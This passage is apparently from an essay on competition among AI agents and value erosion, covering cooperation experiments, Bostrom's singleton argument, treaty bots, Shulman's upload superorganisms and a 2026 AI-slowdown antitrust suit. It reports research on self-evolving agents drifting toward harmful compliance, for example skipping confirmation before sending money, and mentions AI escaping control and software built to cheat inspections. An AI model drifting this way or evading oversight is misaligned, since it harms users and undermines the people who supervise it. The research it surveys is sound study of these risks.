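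When cooperative, aggressive and neutral agents started in equal numbers, cooperators won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance. In all 12 combinations, aggressive agents earned less from cooperators than cooperators earned from each other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, two cooperators earned about 3 points each per round, two aggressive agents about 1 each, and an aggressive agent and a cooperator about 1.9 each.

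Cooperators lost this advantage in a harsher setting, where 8 of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves were switched at random. Aggressive agents then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had done worst in the donation game. The change of game may explain part of this difference.

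Group size matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three recent models in three games where everyone benefits when agents show restraint or contribute to a common fund, but each agent gains by leaving that to others. Agents copied the strategies that earned the most. In large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and left everyone worse off. In groups of four, some cooperation survived in two of the games.

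Small groups can protect cooperation because they vary more in their makeup. If half of all agents cooperate, about one in 16 random groups of four will be all cooperators, and others can see how well that group does. A random group of 100 will almost never be all cooperators. However, the study assumes that users switch to whatever has the highest payoff, with no loyalty to a product or concern for how it behaves.

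### What the agents had to lose

None of these experiments shows a terminal value disappearing. The market changed agents' instructions for doing arithmetic, and the games changed how often agents shared. In the donation game, the instructions told agents to maximize their own resources, so their generosity was at most an instrumental value. The coding agents that revised their own statements of values came closer to having a terminal value to lose, but they did not compete to leave copies of themselves.

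The experimenters also decided what would count as success. If they had rewarded agents for accuracy in every market or for helping strangers, other traits would have spread. Their results show how selection works once someone has set the payoffs, but not which payoffs real markets will produce or what would happen if nobody set them.

Most of the experiments are also too short and too small to detect weak selection. Suppose half of 20 agents spend 1% of their income on music and leave about 1% fewer successors as a result. After 25 generations, their share would fall from 50% to about 44%, a loss of roughly one agent, which random variation could easily hide. The experiments produced large effects because they applied strong selection, for example by removing half the population each generation.

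A more direct test would need agents that pursue some goal in many situations even though doing so gains them nothing. The agents would also have to know they were competing, so that they could choose to postpone that goal. Researchers could then end the competition and see whether the survivors resumed pursuing the goal.

### Drift without an attacker

Many agents now store memories, rules and skills from past tasks and use them later. An agent that keeps whatever worked applies a kind of selection to its own habits, so its behaviour could change without competition between agents.

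Some evidence suggests that agents can become less safe as they update themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents complied with more harmful requests after storing experience from carrying out tasks. Storing examples of refusals limited the problem, but agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. *SEABench* (2026) tested personal assistants over long series of tasks without an attacker, and used paired runs to trace later failures to the agents' own earlier updates. For example, an assistant might learn to skip confirmation where that is harmless, then skip it before sending money.

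*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that existing research does not establish how often agents drift without an attacker. Many studies deliberately insert harmful material, which shows that an agent is vulnerable but not how it would behave if left alone.

Even studies that vary the amount of harmful material can be hard to interpret. In one benchmark that the survey describes, agents learned skills from a series of tasks and were then tested in new sessions. The measured rate of harm was 41.3% after nine malicious learning tasks and 16% after none. The 16% might reflect drift or how the agents behaved from the start.

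Chen and colleagues propose testing the two separately. To look for drift without an attacker, researchers would give an agent only ordinary successes, failures and corrections, and repeatedly ask it the same set of safety questions. They would also record which updates the agent rejected, since the updates it kept aren't enough to show what it was selecting for. The agent's answers could get better or worse, so researchers would have to judge the direction of any change as well as its size.

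## What could stop the process, and at what cost?

In the simulated arithmetic market, the researchers' choice of what to charge for determined whether careful agents survived. Bostrom argues that a society might have to make the same kind of choice deliberately. If competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, he sees only two remedies. Society could prevent pure fitness-maximizers from arising, or change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some niche.

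### Changing what counts as fit

Bostrom calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main defence, because even perfect copying would preserve any fitness-maximizers already in the population. He would accept narrow bans as a supplement, such as a ban on building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

He therefore relies on changing which agents prosper. Laws and customs always help determine who is strong, so this is not simply propping up the weak. A skilled burglar, for example, does better in a town without police. The change also need not affect most fitness-maximizers. Many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans, and only those that shrink the niches open to eudaemonic agents would be a threat.

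The simplest policy would be to ban whatever threatens eudaemonic agents, such as outsourcing mental functions to unconscious modules. But a ban would stop outsourcing even where it is most productive. Bostrom thinks it would be more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic agents, so that agents would still outsource where the returns are greatest.

### A tax that equalises growth

A short calculation shows how large such a tax might have to be. As before, growers reinvest all their income, while spenders devote a share s of theirs to music. A government now taxes the growers' income at a rate τ and gives the money to the spenders, who reinvest it. If spenders own a share p of all holdings, the two groups grow at these rates:

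growers: (1 − τ) × r

spenders: (1 − s) × r + τ × r × (1 − p) / p

The rates are equal when τ = s × p. The table shows the result when r is 5% a year and spenders devote 10% of their income to music.

| Spenders' share of holdings | Tax on growers' income | Subsidy, as a share of spenders' own income | Growth of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 4.51% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |
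| 10% | 1% | 9% | 4.95% |

The tax needed to hold the shares steady falls as spenders become scarcer, because more growers pay it and fewer spenders need support. A government that waited until spenders owned only 10% would need a higher tax than that to restore the share they had lost.

Growers might try to avoid the tax by playing music themselves. In the middle row they would gain nothing, because the 5% they saved in tax and the 5% subsidy would only cover the 10% they spent on music. With a more generous subsidy, they would start to play for the money, so music would survive even if the love of it disappeared.

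The policy also slows growth. When spenders own half of everything, the economy grows at 4.75% a year, compared with 5% if everyone were a grower. After a century, it would be about 22% smaller as a result.

### Why free markets might not be enough

Governments today see no need to tax investment just to make people spend more on enjoying themselves. If people value music, they can buy it. Bostrom gives three reasons why leaving such spending to individual choice might not protect eudaemonic agents.

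Their property might not be secure. Either side could rob the other, by force or through unfair laws, but the more productive side would probably take more than it lost.

Values may also change. If some eudaemonic agents or their successors became fitness-maximizers, at least as many fitness-maximizers would have to become eudaemonic to make up for it.

Finally, people might leave the expense to others. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, and each dollar given to a conservation fund is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of them. A dollar then does $10 of good in total, but the giver gets back almost nothing. If everyone gave $1,000, everyone would receive a benefit worth $10,000, yet each person does better by keeping the money. This reasoning applies only to people who care whether eudaemonic agents exist at all, since someone who just wants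 to enjoy her own concerns has good reason to pay for them herself.

### Why one region might not manage alone

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could keep such a policy going. A country could tax its own growers, but selection among countries would then favor those that did not. If the country in the middle row of the table started with 99% of the world's resources and its rivals grew at the full 5%, its share would fall to 1% in about 3,700 years. If resources doubled every month, the same drop would take 22 years.

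As Bostrom notes, the country would not fall behind if the policy made it more productive. Some protections might do this, such as laws that made agents trust each other more, but a subsidy for something that only uses up resources would not.

A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can grow more slowly without being outcompeted. Bostrom uses the term broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could leave most of life alone, but it would have to prevent internal rivals from overthrowing it and distant colonies from breaking away. Bostrom suggests giving colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their successors. A singleton could also delay expansion into space until it could do this reliably.

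### Whether anything less would do

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

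Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If nothing else could prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three conditions fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the others have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition about a 79% chance. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, and an evolutionary future would not necessarily be bad.

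The need for a singleton would shrink most if defenders had an advantage over attackers. Farming peoples couldn't reach the Andaman Islands until ships improved, so the islanders could remain hunter-gatherers, as some still are, whatever happened on the mainland. Secure borders could similarly let a region subsidize music for as long as it liked. But the islanders kept only their islands, while farmers took most of the good land elsewhere. Unclaimed stars would likewise go to regions that grew faster than the one subsidizing music.

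A large lead would delay the outcome. If the country in the example started with 90% of the world's resources, its share would take about 880 years to fall to 50%, or just over five years if resources doubled every month. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That would require a bigger advantage than Britain had, because a country that started with 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor would reach about 76%. It might then be strong enough to disarm everyone else, but in that case it would have become a singleton.

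Treaties can work without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Great powers have more to hide than fishers and more to gain by cheating. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit money in advance, which they would lose if they broke the rules. If cheating would gain a country $100 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion. No deposit would be large enough if cheating let a country take over the world, because it could then take its money back.

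Rivals might also build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement whatever their makers later wanted. Each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a flaw in the design. In 2015, a programming contest asked people to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but cheated. The winning program passed expert review, yet it could classify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by reading each other's code. Assadi doubts this, because the inner workings of a neural network may be as hard for an AI to read as our brains are for us.

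If a treaty permanently bound every power, Bostrom would probably call the result a singleton. So his claim is less extreme than it sounds, and the disagreement over treaties is partly about what "singleton" means. Defence is a real alternative, but it protects only what an agent already has.

### Permanent alliances

If nobody created a singleton and agents went to war over resources, Bostrom expects shifting alliances that include both eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers, not a war between the two types. The less efficient type might therefore survive, although biology suggests it would die out. If agents could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, each alliance would bargain for agents that had not yet chosen a side, and some eudaemonic agents might obtain lasting protection from the eventual winners.

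They could bargain only while the outcome was uncertain, and only if they had something the alliance needed. Bostrom also assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The winning alliance would effectively be a singleton, so he would rather create one directly and avoid the war.

### Copies that share values

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how groups of uploads might keep commitments more easily. Members of a "superorganism" share aims and would accept deletion to serve them. An upload could save a copy of itself when it is rested and alert, and the group could then run a fresh instance of that copy for each short task and delete it when the task is done. This could make the group several times as productive. It would also prevent value drift, because no instance would run long enough for its values to change.

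Copies with tested loyalties could serve as police, soldiers, officials and treaty inspectors. Two rival states could each contribute copies to a joint team that looked for forbidden weapons. Its members would send only short public messages, so nobody could hide secrets in them, and any member could raise the alarm. The states would regularly restore the team to its saved condition, so it would forget whatever might help an attacker. Shulman thinks that enough such teams could join many superorganisms into a singleton, and that uploads would have good reason to create one before competition changed their values.

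The same abilities could do great harm. A government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident, whether to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would be horrified, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as routine deletions and replace the lost members. And if superorganisms took over because they were more productive, uploads that did not care about their own survival would have displaced those that did, which is a kind of value erosion.

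In a blog post written in reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that successful organisms and companies share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. Parts of a big system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and correcting the differences may take many resources. If a group keeps returning to a single saved copy, it also loses what each copy learned on the job, and there may be no easy way to merge what several copies have learned. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

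This is a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would grow to the size of the world through efficiency alone. It is a weaker objection to the inspection teams, because a treaty inspector doesn't have to be very inventive and the job requires forgetting.

### The case against restraint

The power to stop competition could do more damage than competition itself. Carlsmith, who favours some limits, compares the attempt to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A government that wanted to stop locusts might have to suppress new kinds of agent before they had done anything wrong. Carlsmith also warns people not to compare competition with the form of control they prefer, because they may get a different one.

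The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* considers global despotism the worst danger, though a less likely one than the loss of diversity or of any chance to emigrate. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global dictatorship could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no free country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

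A well-meaning world government might also decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems and legal codes become more tangled and harder to change as they age, that older companies grow more slowly, and that empires rise and fall. Whole industries and ecosystems, however, keep improving because new members replace old ones. A world government would have no replacement, so any failure would affect everyone. Hanson asks which kind of system global governance would resemble but doesn't claim to know. A world government with many separate parts might decay more slowly.

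A competent world government could make matters worse. Hanson has long promoted "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at blocking rivals while its population, though happy, shrank towards extinction.

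He worries about this because he thinks cultures need some competition. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, so little selection remains to remove customs that would eventually ruin the people who follow them. On this view, values would keep drifting if competition stopped, and nothing would correct the mistakes. But competition corrects only mistakes that reduce fitness. If love of music is one of those, competition would remove it, which is the kind of erosion people fear.

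Bostrom accepts that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing others, including permanent oppression. He answers the fear that a singleton would stagnate by saying it could allow experiments and intervene only if one turned out badly. That would require officials to notice failures in time and admit their own mistakes, which they would be more likely to do if rivals could show them a better way.

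Limiting competition could also leave a civilization weak. When an audience member asked what would happen if such a civilization met aliens who had never limited theirs, Carlsmith agreed that it would probably lose or get caught up in an arms race. He guesses that life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach, which would make this danger small. Rivals closer to home, such as a colony that escaped control, might be a more likely threat.

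Assadi suggests that if competition shapes history more than people's decisions do, a decision to stop competition may not achieve much either. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

### Narrower limits

Some of these dangers would be smaller if the limits applied only to how AI systems reproduce. Müller and colleagues favour a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as does Boudry. Such a ban would help keep people in control of copying. It would require inspecting AI developers and large computing centres, but not controlling how everyone lives. The International Atomic Energy Agency might be a partial model. According to Assadi, it helps countries use civilian nuclear power, and withholds that help from any that it finds breaking their treaty obligations by trying to build nuclear weapons.

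A limit on copying might not stop erosion. Suppose a law allowed each agent exactly one successor. Growers could no longer outnumber music lovers, but they would still save more and come to own more. If agents could sell their right to a successor, growers would eventually buy many of these rights. And if people decided which agents were copied, they might still choose only the most productive ones.

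The objective tests that Harris proposes would at least make it harder for programs to win computing power by deceiving the people who choose between them. He also tentatively recommends limiting how much any program can earn, which might also free programs to do things that don't help them compete. If every program that scored at least 90% on a task received the same computing power, one capable of scoring 95% could devote some of its effort to other things without receiving less. But a company that stopped rewarding improvement above 90% could lose customers to one that didn't.

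Neither limits on replication nor objective tests would stop companies and countries from competing to produce the most capable systems.

### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Several AI companies tried to restrain this competition in 2026. In July, senior employees of leading companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and strengthen safety measures. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

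Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. They argue that consumers are harmed by getting less for their money when companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would require (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Their lawyer also warned that AI could escape human control if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determined its safety. No court has yet established that the companies made the alleged agreement.

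Coordination should have been easy here, because there were few companies and all four leaders said they wanted a slower race. But antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. To customers, a safety pact can look much like a cartel, since both delay better products. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to protect their profits.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But according to the July statement, competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government's permission would let American companies agree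 among themselves, but it would not bind developers in other countries.
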